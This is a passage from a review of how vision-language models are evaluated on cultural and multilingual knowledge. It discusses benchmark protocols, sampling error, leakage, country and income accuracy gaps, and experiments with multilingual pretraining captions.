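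share known = (accuracy − 25) ÷ 75

Adjusted for random guessing, local-language scores would be 23% for LLaVA-NeXT, 43% for Pangea and 73% for GPT-4o. These figures are rough because models often rule out one or two options instead of choosing blindly. Still, the adjustment makes Pangea's lead over LLaVA-NeXT look larger than it does in the raw scores.

### How the protocol changes the result

A model's CVQA score can differ between papers. Romero and colleagues measured GPT-4o at 75.4% in English and 74.3% in local languages, while Yue and colleagues report 79.1% and 79.4%. The questions were the same, so the difference must come from the prompts, the scoring or the version of GPT-4o.

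Removing the answer options has a much larger effect. Romero and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 the questions without them and calculated which of the four answers it was most likely to write out in full. Its accuracy in English fell from 49.6% to 30%, barely better than the 25% or so expected from guessing. Part of the drop may be an artefact, because a long answer can get a lower probability just for being long. But users rarely give a model four options, so the lower figure is probably closer to their experience.

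*Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* mainly studies the effects of switching off selected neurons, but it also reports CVQA scores for intact models from all three families. On questions in English, median accuracy across 25 cultural groups was about 60% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and about 50% for both Pangea-7B and LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B. Pangea's 8.7-point lead over LLaVA in English in 2024 had nearly disappeared.

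Three things had changed:

- The LLaVA model was a different one. Yue and colleagues tested a version of LLaVA-NeXT with Vicuna as its language model, and the later study used the Mistral version.
- The answer format was stricter. Yue and colleagues followed the prompts that worked best for each model according to its developers. The later study gave every model the same prompt and required the full text of the chosen option. If a program couldn't match the answer to an option, it counted as wrong.
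- The averaging was different. The later study's pooled groups for India, Indonesia and Spanish combine 17 of the 39 pairs into three.

A better language model might have helped LLaVA catch up, but it can't explain why Pangea's score fell by about 15 points. Pooling explains little of the drop, since weighting Pangea's results by the number of questions raises its mean by only about one point. The most likely remaining causes are the prompt and the answer format. Pangea may have been able to answer many of the questions but failed to give its answers in the required form.

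Its results for Japan fit this explanation. Pangea got about 22% right, no better than guessing, even though its training data includes Japanese instructions and captions. LLaVA scored 33% and Qwen2.5-VL 40%, so the Japanese questions were probably hard as well. Pangea's 22% may be a poor measure of how much it had learned about Japan.

The averages printed in the study's results table don't match the figures for the groups. On one half of the questions, Pangea's average is listed as 59%, but Pangea scores that high on only two of the 25 groups. A simple mean of the groups over both halves is about 48% for LLaVA, 48% for Pangea and 58% for Qwen2.5-VL. The printed averages therefore show a Pangea lead of six or seven points that the group results don't support.

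Qwen2.5-VL's lead of about ten points looks more reliable, since it appears in both the medians and the means, but some of it could come from following the format instructions better. The comparison also doesn't measure performance in local languages, where Pangea's training should help it most.

### Sampling error

Even with a fixed protocol, a score for one country rests on a small sample of questions. The usual margin of error, at 95% confidence, is:

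margin = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) ÷ n )

Here p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. With 200 questions and an accuracy of 50%:

margin = 1.96 × √( 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200 ) ≈ 0.07

If a model scores 50% for one country, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 43% to 57%. The margin of error for the difference between two such countries is about 10 points, because both scores are uncertain. Many scores in a ranking of CVQA's 39 country-language pairs differ by less than that. For all of CVQA, which has over 10,000 questions, the margin is about one point.

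The true margins are somewhat wider because CVQA has about two questions per image, and a model that fails to recognise a temple will probably get both questions about it wrong. If the results for two questions on the same image correlate at 0.3, the margin for a country grows from 7 points to about 8.

On questions asked in English, LLaVA-1.5 scored 60.7% for Brazil and 40% for Mongolia. Chance is very unlikely to produce a difference of about 20 points. The model may have learned less about Mongolia, or the Mongolian team may have written harder questions.

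The later study split each group's questions in half, which shows how stable the scores are. For most groups, the scores on the two halves are fairly close. But Pangea scored 38% on one half of Pakistan's questions and 63% on the other, and its two scores for Sri Lanka differ by 28 points. With just over 100 questions in each half, chance should produce differences of up to about 13 points. A difference in difficulty doesn't explain the gaps either, since Qwen2.5-VL's scores on the two halves differ by less than 3 points for both countries. Irregular answer formatting is again a possible explanation.

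Newer benchmarks more often report their uncertainty. *MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026), for example, gives margins of about 3 points for each language.

### Guessing without the image, translation and leakage

A model can sometimes answer a question correctly without the knowledge the question is supposed to test. If the wrong options are implausible, the model may not need the image. CVQA's reviewers looked for such questions by hand, but a person may not notice a clue that a model can use.

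In *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) describe PoVisLE, a test of Polish culture and language with 2,366 questions about 1,117 images. They ran the questions through language models without the images and rewrote or removed those the models could still answer. They also showed models the images and answer options without the questions, and reviewed any question that about 60% or more of the models got right.

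The evaluation repeated each multiple-choice question with the options in a different rotation and gave credit only if the model chose correctly every time. With four options, a model that picked letters at random would succeed on about 0.4% of questions, but one that guessed an answer and kept choosing it regardless of its letter would still succeed on about a quarter.

On the finished test, the best model, Qwen3.5-397B, got 66% of the multiple-choice questions right. Without the image it got 29%, only slightly more than a consistent guesser would, so the questions do require the pictures. Without the question it still got 56%, presumably because the image and the options often make the question obvious, as when four names of dishes appear next to a photograph of a dish. This isn't necessarily a flaw, since the model still has to recognise the dish. But it suggests that many multiple-choice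 questions, probably including CVQA's, test whether a model can match a picture to a name and require little reasoning about the question.

Translation can also distort a comparison between languages. CVQA's annotators wrote in the local language first, so a clumsy translation into English would lower the English score and make the gap between English and the local language look smaller. In xMMMU, another part of PangeaBench, GPT-4o translated 300 college-level questions from English into six languages, so translation errors would lower the scores in those languages and make the gap look larger.

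Another problem is leakage, where a model's training data includes the test questions or images, so its score partly measures memory. Romero and colleagues compared CVQA results on the annotators' own photographs with results on web images. In English, LLaVA-1.5 scored 48.8% on the annotators' photographs and 49.7% on web images. In local languages, it scored 34.2% and 37.4%. These differences are small and could be due to subject matter, since food pictures were the most likely to be the annotators' own and pictures of celebrities the least likely. The comparison also can't detect later leaks. CVQA has been public since 2024, so any newer model may have trained on its questions.

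About 29% of PoVisLE's images come from the annotators' private collections. Dadas, Perełkiewicz and colleagues (2026) went further with another Polish test, *PUMA*, and released only a sample of their questions. Withholding the rest protects the test but makes it harder for outsiders to check the questions.

### Results from 2026

For open models, recent CVQA scores are not dramatically higher than those of 2024. In *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model*, Cahyawijaya, Limkonchotiwat and colleagues (2026) report 67.2% for Google's open 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and 68.8% for a version they adapted to Southeast Asia. Both scores are below the 79% that Yue and colleagues reported for GPT-4o, though the protocols may differ.

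A broad benchmark can miss a model's weakness on a particular region. Gemma 3 scored 67.8% on the Southeast Asian part of CVQA, slightly above its overall CVQA result, but only 41.0% on SEA-VQA, a test specifically about Southeast Asian culture. The adapted version scored 61.7% on SEA-VQA.

This is one reason researchers now build tests of a single culture, with more questions and more local detail. PUMA has 300 questions about images, 100 each on Polish history and culture, contemporary life, and geography and the environment. The models write their own answers, and a program reduces the Polish words to their base forms and checks for required words or phrases. PoVisLE mixes open-ended, multiple-choice and yes/no questions, and also covers language, including dialects and slang. The table gives the mean score across PUMA's three image categories and PoVisLE's overall score. "Thinking" means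 that the model reasons at length before it answers.

| Model | PUMA images | PoVisLE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 75% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 74% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 65.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (open) | 47% | 71.5% thinking, 58.3% without |
| Gemma 4 31B (open) | 38% | 66.8% thinking, 58.6% without |
| GPT-4o | 43% | – |

PUMA tests detailed knowledge of one country. GPT-4o, the best model on CVQA in 2024, answers less than half of PUMA's image questions correctly, while the best 2026 model answers more than four fifths correctly. Some of the remaining errors may come from refusals rather than missing knowledge, since Dadas and colleagues found that GPT models often refused to identify people or works of art, even historical ones.

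The best open model has caught up with commercial models on one test of Polish culture but not on the other. On PUMA, Qwen3.5-397B is 27 points behind GPT-5.5 and 36 behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. On PoVisLE, it beats every model tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. The choice of competitors explains some of this difference, because Kołos and colleagues didn't test Gemini or the largest Claude model on PoVisLE. Thinking also adds 13 points to Qwen's PoVisLE score. The answer format seems less important, since Qwen led GPT-5.4 by 8 points even on PoVisLE's open-ended questions. PUMA may depend more on recalling particular people, places and events, for which the largest commercial models have an advantage.

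Specialisation in Polish did not make up for a weaker model. LLaVA-Bielik, an 11-billion-parameter model adapted to Polish, scored 36.9% on PoVisLE. Qwen3.5-9B, a general model of similar size, scored 37.6% with thinking mode off and 47.0% with it on.

A test that covers only one culture can't measure a gap between cultures. Gemini's 83% score on Polish images, for example, doesn't show whether it would do better or worse on French or Nigerian ones. *ValueGround* (2026) compares countries on visual questions about values. Models are given a country and choose between two images that represent different values. Six recent models averaged 68.8% for the United States and 58.1% for Mexico, with Germany and Britain near the top and Turkey and India near the bottom. Guessing would score about 50%, so the 10.7-point gap between the United States and Mexico is substantial.

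The gap between models' scores in English and in local languages has closed further, at least for strong models and widely written languages. GPT-4o had already closed it on CVQA in 2024. Kołos and colleagues translated 465 PoVisLE questions into English and German and corrected the translations by hand. Qwen3.5-397B with thinking scored about 7 points lower in either language than in Polish. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemma 4 also did worse in translation, though GPT-5.4 improved in English. Weaker models tended to do better in English, where Qwen3.5-9B gained 8 points. Some of the strong models' losses may come from questions about Polish words and grammar, which don't translate well, and the open-ended questions still required answers in Polish.

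Qwen models have also improved on MultiInpaintCOCO, which tests whether models can match captions with very similar images. With instructions in French, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 49.6% across 14 languages and Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 58.1%. The score for the weakest language rose from 25% to 41%, while the score for the strongest rose by only 2 points. The images are variations on COCO photographs, so the gain is in language ability, not cultural knowledge.

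Models still have trouble with text inside images. *MInfoVisQA* (2026) presents the same charts and tables in 24 languages. When the questions stayed in English and the language of the chart changed, GPT-6 Astra's score fell by about 3 points and MiniMax-M3's by 11, even on questions whose answers needed no translation. Gabburo, Baiamonte and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models*, tested 45 open models on documents in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The gap between the strongest and weakest language was no smaller for larger models, although all five languages have plenty of training data.

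The largest remaining gaps are probably for languages with little text online. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) tests knowledge with riddles rather than photographs, so it evaluates the language model, not the vision encoder. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 averaged 43% and 39% on the eight hardest communities, about half their overall accuracy. Across all the models, accuracy fell from 37.0% for languages with many web pages to 12.7% for those with the fewest.

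However, the number of web pages doesn't fully explain the scores, which differed widely even among communities whose languages have similar amounts of text online. Sudanese Arabic was among the eight hardest even though Arabic as a whole has abundant text, which suggests that a model can have a lot of data in a language but little about some of the people who speak it.

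## Accuracy by country and household income

Tests that cover many countries can show whether models' errors follow a pattern, and researchers disagree about what the pattern is. On the "Western bias" account, models do best on Europe, North America and other Western countries. On the "over-represented countries" account, they do best on the countries that appear most often in their training data. Both predict high scores for the United States. Their predictions differ for India and China, which are not Western but appear often on the web, and for small European countries such as Luxembourg.

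### Naming the country of a photograph

Kadiyala, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Cultural Representation Disparities in Vision-Language Models*, asked six models which country a photograph came from. They used Country211, which OpenAI built from Flickr photographs with GPS coordinates. It has 100 photographs for each of 211 countries and territories. The models, all from 2024 or 2025, were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, and two sizes each of Google's Gemma 3 and Cohere's Aya Vision. Each model answered in three formats:

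- an open question, with average accuracy across countries of 25%;
- a multiple-choice question with four wrong countries chosen at random (75%);
- a multiple-choice question whose wrong options were neighbouring or culturally similar countries (62%).

The table compares what the two accounts predict with what happened.

| Country | Western bias predicts | Over-representation predicts | Open question | Similar options |
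|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Low | High | 78% | 90% |
| China | Low | High | 59% | 79% |
| Belgium | High | Low | 21% | 45% |
| Luxembourg | High | Low | 13% | 22% |
| Iceland | High | Low | 69% | 82% |
| Cambodia | Low | Low | 63% | 81% |

Japan had the highest score on the open question, 81%, while the United States scored 67%. Kadiyala and colleagues conclude that the errors don't consistently favour the West and instead reflect the over-representation of certain countries in training data. The results for India, China, Belgium and Luxembourg fit this explanation, but those for Iceland and Cambodia are harder to explain this way.

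The regional averages seem to show the same pattern, with South Asia at 49%, East Asia at 44%, North America at 42% and Western Europe at 31%. Central Africa (12%) and Central America (11%) have the lowest averages. However, the North American figure matches the mean of the United States, Canada, Mexico, Greenland and Bermuda. Without Greenland and Bermuda, the mean is 54%, which would put North America first.

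A high score for a country can also come from a habit of guessing it. All six models named the United States, India and Brazil too often, and many of their wrong guesses for African and rural South American photographs were India. Suppose a model recognises 60% of Indian photographs and answers "India" for a fifth of the photographs it can't place. Its accuracy for India is then:

60% + 0.2 × 40% = 68%

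The multiple-choice results suggest that models choose well-known countries when they are unsure. South Africa's score rose from 83% to 94% and Australia's from 70% to 88% when the answer options were similar countries, which should have made the questions harder. Presumably they were the most familiar names on those lists. In North Africa, with similar options, Morocco scored 85%, Tunisia 40%, Algeria 30% and Libya 23%.

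A few of the lowest scores are probably poor measures of the models' ability. Namibia scored 0% on the open question but over 80% in both multiple-choice formats. The 0% may be a data error, because Country211 labels photographs with country codes and Namibia's two-letter code is NA, which data software often reads as a missing value. The dataset also counts territories as countries, so "France" is presumably marked wrong for Guadeloupe, which scored 1.5%. With 100 photographs per country, chance could account for much of India's 11-point lead over the United States.

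The language of the prompt had little effect on average accuracy, which changed by less than 2 points when Kadiyala and colleagues asked the multiple-choice questions in English, Hindi, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish. Spanish prompts raised accuracy on photographs of Spain but barely on those of Latin America, while Portuguese prompts raised it for Brazil and lowered it for Portugal.

Flickr users choose what to photograph, and a tourist in Cambodia is likely to choose a temple. *VLMs as GeoGuessr Masters* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) partly avoided this selection bias by using Google Street View. One part of the test has ten images from each of ten cities in six countries. Averaged over four models, accuracy at naming the country was 85% for the United States, 79% for India, 70% for Brazil, 65% for Australia, 59% for Russia and 57% for Nigeria.

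India's lead over Australia is partly due to one weak model, LLaVA-1.6-13B, which named Australia correctly only 3% of the time and often chose American cities instead. Without LLaVA, India still leads 94% to 86%. This is better evidence against a simple Western bias than the Flickr photographs, although it covers only six countries.

GPT-4o also tended to guess famous places within countries. It answered "Lagos" for 44% of the Nigerian images, though only 10% came from there.

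Naming a country also tests only a small part of how well a model serves the people who live there. Luxembourg's score rises from 22% to 62% when the wrong options are chosen at random, so the difficulty is largely in telling it from its neighbours. A model that mistakes a kitchen in Luxembourg for a German one may still identify everything in it. Luxembourg's low score is therefore weaker evidence against Western bias than India's high score.

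### Knowledge of cultural heritage

Results seem to favor Western countries more when the questions are about practices rather than places. In *GIMMICK*, Schneider, Holtermann and colleagues built a benchmark from UNESCO's records of intangible heritage, such as festivals, crafts and rituals. It covers 728 practices from 144 countries, which UNESCO groups into six regions. They tested 20 VLMs and 11 text-only language models on six tasks, all in English.

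| Task | Items | Pattern across regions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about an image | 2,233 | West highest, sub-Saharan Africa lowest |
| Answer a question about a ten-second video | 1,809 | Much the same |
| Describe the practice | 728 | West ahead of sub-Saharan Africa, mainly for commercial models |
| Name the practice | 728 | Small differences |
| Choose its country from others in the same region | 982 | Small differences |
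| Choose its region | 759 | West lowest |

On the image questions, the largest open models, with 72 to 78 billion parameters, averaged 24.0% for Western Europe and North America and 9.3% for sub-Saharan Africa. GPT-4o had the best overall score, at only 25.4%. The African scores were about 63% below the Western ones for the smallest models and still 42% below for the commercial models, which were the strongest.

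The last row of the table reverses the usual ranking, with models placing African ceremonies in Africa more reliably than Western ones in the West. They still answered fewer questions about the African ceremonies correctly. Schneider and colleagues suggest that non-Western practices are easier to place because they have more distinctive visual and linguistic features. Country211 and GIMMICK seem to disagree, perhaps because a model can recognise that a photograph comes from India without knowing what the people in it are doing.

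Accuracy also varied by topic. Commercial models answered 30% of the questions about food correctly but only 8% of those about rituals and 10% of those about festivals.

GPT-4o drafted the image questions from UNESCO's descriptions, and 18 trained annotators from all six regions checked them. An answer was marked correct only if it began with the expected words, which penalised alternative spellings of local terms. When Schneider and colleagues rescored the answers with GPT-4o as a judge, the scores rose but the regional pattern remained. They also checked the probability Qwen2-VL assigned to the correct answers. Its two larger versions assigned them lower probabilities for Arab and African practices than for Western, Eastern European and Asian ones, so spelling alone doesn't explain the gap.

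Naming the country for a model raised its accuracy on the image questions by around 50% for most regions and nearly doubled it for sub-Saharan Africa. The gain for sub-Saharan Africa is still smaller in percentage points, because doubling a score of 9% adds 9 points while a 50% improvement on 24% adds 12. Naming the country would therefore not close the gap between regions.

GIMMICK can't settle the dispute over India, China and Luxembourg. It has about 16 image questions per country, and Schneider and colleagues say that judgements about single countries are not informative. Its regional averages combine Luxembourg with the United States, and India and China with small Pacific islands. A Western lead in these averages fits either account, because the Western region also contains several of the countries mentioned most often in captions.

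### Matching faces to countries

*Cultural Awareness in Vision-Language Models* measures associations rather than accuracy. Madasu, Lal and Howard gave four models (ALIP, LaCLIP, OpenCLIP and BLIP-2) photographs of faces from six racial groups, and recorded which description, such as "A person from China", each model matched most closely to each face. Each group had a list of eight or ten countries. BLIP-2 matched 67% of White faces to the United States and 80% of Black faces to the Democratic Republic of Congo. These matches can't be scored as right or wrong, since a Black face could belong to someone from any country on the list.

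Madasu and colleagues then added traits to the descriptions and interpreted the results as evidence of positive and negative stereotypes. BLIP-2 matched 86% of Black faces to the Democratic Republic of Congo when the trait was "criminal" and 91% when it was "hardworking". For South Asian faces, it chose Bhutan 81% of the time for "smart" and 99% for "lazy". Whether the trait was positive or negative, BLIP-2 matched Black faces to one of two African countries and South Asian faces almost always to Bhutan, which is itself a crude stereotype. For East Asian faces, the country changed with the trait. BLIP-2 chose Japan 77% of the time for "talented" and the Philippines 95% for "criminal", but the Philippines was also its most frequent choice for "hardworking".

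Neither account of accuracy predicts BLIP-2's preference for Bhutan, a country of under a million people. The preference may be a quirk of how the model represents the country's name.

### Income within countries

A country's average can hide large differences between its households. Dollar Street, the collection of household photographs used in several of the earlier studies, records each family's income. According to *Culture Affordance Atlas*, it has 38,479 photographs from 63 countries, organised into 291 topics such as toothbrushes, toilet paper and cooking. Monthly household incomes range from about $27 to $19,671, adjusted for purchasing power. The number of photographs per country ranges from 45 for Canada to 4,704 for India.

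GeoDE, a crowdsourced dataset for comparing recognition across world regions, covers 40 kinds of object, including houses, flags and cars. Using the same list for every region makes them easier to compare, but it leaves out objects that are common in only some of them. The *Atlas* lists 100 objects that appeared rarely in its relabelled version of Dollar Street, such as calabashes and earthen pots. Five of them were among Dollar Street's own topics, and none was among GeoDE's classes.

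Several studies have found that models recognise everyday objects from poorer homes less often. Basu and colleagues cite one by Gustafson and colleagues in which CLIP and other popular models performed worse as income fell. Part of this gap comes from the labels. To estimate how often Dollar Street's labels are wrong, Nwatu and colleagues had LLaVA caption each photograph and GPT-4 pick out the object that served the labelled purpose. On average, the object didn't match the label in 38% of a topic's photographs. Some of these mismatches are probably LLaVA's mistakes, which may be more common for objects from poor homes.

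They then replaced labels such as "bed" with functions such as "object that provides a place to sleep" and measured how closely CLIP matched them to the photographs. The gap between high- and low-income homes shrank by a median of 6 percentage points but didn't close. Some of CLIP's apparent failures were therefore reasonable, because the label didn't fit the object.

Better models don't necessarily close the accuracy gap between higher- and lower-income households. *STAMP* (2026) compares image classifiers on 1,600 Dollar Street photographs from households with monthly incomes between $210 and $1,841. The stronger classifiers improved accuracy by roughly the same proportion at all income levels, so they gained more percentage points on higher-income homes. For example, a 10% relative improvement would raise one group from 70% to 77% and another from 50% to 55%, widening the gap from 20 points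 to 22.

Those results are for models that match or classify images, but Huang and colleagues provide related evidence about city wealth for models that write answers. The other part of their Street View test covers 60 large cities. They class 20 of these as developed because they are among the 50 cities with the most millionaires. Average accuracy at naming the country was 71% for the developed cities and 57% for the other 40. The gap was 17 points for LLaVA, 11 for GPT-4o and 9 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini was almost equally accurate for both groups at naming the city itself.

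City size had a similar effect, with accuracy of 70% for cities of over 10 million people and 56% for smaller ones. Large cities tend to have more millionaires, so the two effects are hard to separate. It is also hard to tell a household's income from its street.

The effects of country and income are hard to separate in the Dollar Street dataset, because poor households are more common in some countries than in others. A model might do badly on a photograph of a stove because the family is poor or because the stove is from Malawi. Comparing rich and poor homes within one country would help isolate the effect of income, and India has enough photographs to make this practical.

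### From correlation to cause

To show that training share drives accuracy, researchers would need to measure both for the same models. Kadiyala and colleagues measured accuracy but not training share, and offered over-representation in the training data as a possible explanation. They cite *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models* (2023), in which people in 27 countries rated how well generated images reflected their surroundings. Only the United States and India scored above 3 out of 5, and the ratings did not correlate with GDP per person. That study didn't measure training share either, but it suggests that the training data may contain many images from residents of populous countries.

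Basu and colleagues measured countries' shares of training data by the places that captions mention, and found that these shares correlated strongly with total GDP. In Re-LAION, one of their three datasets, the correlation was only 0.22 with GDP per person and 0.26 with population. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, measured the shares in five datasets with a simpler method that searches captions and their metadata for the names of countries, nationalities and cities. Total GDP alone accounted for about 61% of the variation in countries' shares, tourist arrivals for 35%, population for 25%, GDP per person for 21% and internet use for 11%. Adding any of the other variables to total GDP barely improved the fit. Nayeem and Rafiei present these associations as descriptive, not causal.

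India and China have large economies but modest incomes per person, so these findings support the over-representation account's claim that both are prominent in training data. The most prominent country varies by dataset. The United States leads in four of Nayeem and Rafiei's five datasets, but Iceland leads in CC12M with 10.2% of the captions they could match to a country, ahead of the United States, China and India. China has the most mentions in LAION-400M. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* reports that the United States ranks third in that dataset overall but first among images that show people.

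This flexibility makes it easy to fit the explanation to a result afterwards. For example, Iceland's 69% accuracy on Country211 looks less surprising given its share of CC12M. But Nayeem and Rafiei suspect that repeated content inflates that share, and Iceland's landscapes are easy to recognise anyway. The developers of the six models haven't published a breakdown of their image data by country, so outsiders can't check which dataset it resembles.

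The number of captions that mention a country is also a rough measure of what a model could learn about it. Norway appears more often than Mexico in Re-LAION, but its images are less varied and mostly show mountains, scenery and bridges. The counts are especially incomplete for household objects, because 82% to 88% of the English captions that mention a kitchen give no location.

Even with perfect counts, a correlation across countries couldn't separate training share from wealth. Suppose accuracy correlates at 0.7 with training share and also at 0.7 with GDP, and that share and GDP correlate at 0.82, as Basu and colleagues found. Among countries with the same GDP, the correlation between accuracy and share would be:

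(0.7 − 0.7 × 0.82) ÷ √( (1 − 0.7²) × (1 − 0.82²) ) ≈ 0.31

The calculation also gives 0.31 for accuracy and GDP among countries with equal shares, so these numbers would be no reason to prefer either explanation.

Country211 scores follow economic size to some extent. The ten largest economies average 58% on the open question, against 25% for all countries. But Morocco (68%), Nepal (65%), Cambodia (63%) and Bhutan (59%) all score higher than the United Kingdom (50%) and Canada (42%), two of the three countries that dominate English captions. The four higher-scoring countries have distinctive buildings or dress and attract many foreign photographers. Tourism could raise a country's score both by adding training images and by making landmarks more common in its test images.

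Writing visible in the photographs probably matters too. Kadiyala and colleagues found that local-language text and building exteriors were among the most useful clues. Japanese, Greek, Thai and Khmer signs each point mainly to one country, and accuracy was above 60% for Japan, Greece, Thailand and Cambodia. A Spanish sign could come from any of about twenty countries. Accuracy was 5% for Honduras and El Salvador, even though Spanish is not a low-resource language.

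Differences in the test material can also produce a gap. A photograph of a dim room is harder to interpret wherever it was taken, and the questions for one country may be harder than those for another, as may be the case in CVQA. Using Street View images reduces the variation in photographic style, and multiple-choice questions with random options reduce the errors caused by neighbouring countries looking alike. Accuracy on those questions was still only 68% for Central Africa, compared with 86% for South Asia.

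Over-representation therefore has more support than a general preference for the West, which is hard to reconcile with India's results on two different kinds of photograph. Over-representation fits the largest countries, though not Cambodia or Canada. To test whether training share itself matters, researchers must change the data and keep the rest of the model the same. Pouget and colleagues did this with captions and found that training on English captions alone widened the income gap.

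## Experiments that change the image-text pretraining data

Two teams at Google DeepMind ran large experiments on image-text pretraining data. Pouget and colleagues varied the languages of the captions. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, varied the number of distinct examples.

Both used SigLIP, a variant of CLIP that treats each combination of image and caption as a separate yes-or-no question about whether they belong together. For a combination with similarity s, the loss that training tries to reduce is:

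loss = log( 1 + exp( z × (b − t × s) ) )

Here z is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a false one, and t and b are numbers adjusted during training. The loss is low when the image and text are similar in true pairs and dissimilar in false ones.

### English-only, global and translated captions

Pouget and colleagues took their pairs from WebLI, a Google collection of web images with alt text in more than 100 languages. They compared three kinds of training data:

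- English-only data, limited to pairs with an English caption;
- global data, with captions in their original languages;
- translated global data, with the same images as the global data and all non-English captions machine-translated into English.

They trained three models on each kind of data, with different random seeds, to see how much scores varied by chance. Each model processed 10 billion image-text pairs.

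Global image-text pairs differ in content from English-only pairs, and they also make a model of the same size learn many languages. Either difference could explain a poor test result. Translating the global captions into English removes the language difference, so comparing English-only data with translated global data shows the effect of content. That effect includes the captions as well as the images, because translated captions also bring names and details that English captions may lack.

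| Test | English-only | Global | Translated global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Dollar Street objects | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| GeoDE objects | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| MaRVL concepts | 68.3% | 69.1% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| COCO, finding the caption for an image | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |
| COCO, finding the image for a caption | 42.9% | 38.1% | 37.8% |

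Pretraining on translated global data gave higher scores than pretraining on English-only data on the four more diverse tests, and lower scores on ImageNet and COCO, whose photographs are mostly Western. All seven differences were statistically significant. The largest gain was 5.6 points, or about 87 more correct answers, on a test with 1,542 photographs of 884 landmarks in 84 countries. The gain on Dollar Street was only 1.4 points. ImageNet fell by 2.1 points and COCO by 5.3 in one direction and 5.1 in the other, so a developer who looked only at these two tests would choose the English-only data.

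More than half of the landmark gain appeared only after translation. The tests use English names, which puts a model trained on many languages at a disadvantage, and its text encoder has to divide the same capacity among those languages.

The gains were also uneven. On MaRVL, translated global data helped with concepts from Indonesian, Turkish and Chinese speakers but made little difference for Tamil and Swahili. On Dollar Street, the same data raised accuracy for images from Africa and South America but lowered it for those from North America and Europe.

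### The income gap

With English-only data, accuracy on Dollar Street was 29.9% for homes with monthly incomes below $200 and 62.4% for those above $1,998, a gap of 32.5 points. With translated global data, the gap was 27.4 points, so the poorest homes must have gained 5.1 points more than the richest. Because the average gain across all homes was only 1.4 points, accuracy for the richest homes may have fallen.

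This is direct evidence that the choice of captions affects the income gap. Five sixths of the gap remained, which suggests that captions account for only part of it. Some of the rest probably comes from Dollar Street's labels, which fit objects in poor homes less well.

Results from later encoders give less support for the size of the effect. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko et al., 2025) reports the same measure for Google's released models. The original SigLIP, trained on English captions, had gaps of 29 to 32 points across different sizes and resolutions, and a multilingual SigLIP was no better, at 31.6 points. A fall of five points is large compared with the differences between these models, but I would want to see it repeated at other model sizes before relying on the exact figure.

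### Geo-localization as a measure

Pouget and colleagues also introduced a test that leaves out the text encoder. In few-shot geo-localization, a simple classifier learns to predict where a photograph was taken from the image encoder's output, using only 5, 10 or 25 photographs per country or region. The encoder itself stays frozen. The classifier is a matrix W, chosen to minimise:

sum of |W × v − y|² + λ × |W|²

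For each training photograph, v is the encoder's vector and y is a list with a 1 for the correct place and a 0 for every other place. The second term penalises large values in W with strength λ, which helps when there are few examples. With so little training, the classifier can succeed only if the encoder already separates photographs from different places.

The table gives accuracy with ten photographs per place.

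| Test | English-only | Global | Translated global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street, country | 17.5% | 21.5% | 20.4% |
| XM3600, country | 18.6% | 25.8% | 26.0% |
| GeoDE, country | 16.4% | 26.3% | 26.2% |
| GeoDE, region | 32.0% | 40.5% | 41.1% |

Global data gave much better results than English-only data whether or not the captions were translated, and the image encoder learned about as much from captions in the original languages as from translated ones. This matters for VLMs that write answers, because they usually keep the image encoder and discard the text encoder trained with it.

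Results on XM3600 also depend heavily on the task. The English-only models scored 1 to 3 points higher than those trained on translated global data at matching its images with English captions or with translations of captions in other languages. Pouget and colleagues found no statistically significant differences, though with three models per condition they could have missed small ones. But on the same images, global data raised geo-localization accuracy by more than 7 points.

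Their explanation is that XM3600's images are too similar to those already common in English data. A model can match a caption to a tourist's picture of a car without knowing anything about the country. All the models also did better with translated captions than with original English ones, apparently because the non-English annotators had written fuller descriptions. A multilingual retrieval score therefore reflects how well a model handles languages and how thorough the annotators were, and may be a poor measure of cultural knowledge.

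Geo-localization also has limits, because it measures only whether the encoder's output contains information about places, and a VLM needs much more than that to explain a custom. A classifier could identify a country from its road signs, vegetation or electrical sockets even if the encoder confuses two of that country's festivals.

### Combining global and English data

A developer may not have to choose between the two kinds of data. Pouget and colleagues trained models on one kind and then the other, keeping the total amount of training the same, and also tried mixing the two throughout.

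| Training data | Landmarks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| English-only | 43.8% | 70.4% |
| Translated global | 49.5% | 68.2% |
| Translated global, then English for the last sixth | 45.9% | 70.3% |
| English, then translated global for the last sixth | 46.2% | 68.5% |
| Mixed, five parts English-only to one part translated global | 46.4% | 70.3% |
| Mixed in equal parts | 48.3% | 69.7% |

Global pretraining followed by a short period of English tuning matched the English-only model on ImageNet and beat it by about 2 points on landmarks. This remedy takes little compute for anyone who already has a globally trained model, because 50,000 steps of tuning, about a twelfth of a full training run, are often enough. But the tuning removed nearly two thirds of the landmark gain from global pretraining. Mixing global and English data in equal parts kept most of that gain and lowered the ImageNet score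 by less than a point, though it requires training a new model.

Ending training with global data gave a similar landmark score to ending with English data, but left ImageNet accuracy almost 2 points lower. Pouget and colleagues conclude that English-first models remain behind on culturally diverse tests even after global tuning. However, their landmark results suggest that an English-first encoder can catch up on landmarks, given billions of further pairs and some loss of ImageNet accuracy. A model that switched to global data for the last third of its training reached 49.2% on landmarks, about the same as one trained on global data throughout.

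### From one billion to 100 billion examples

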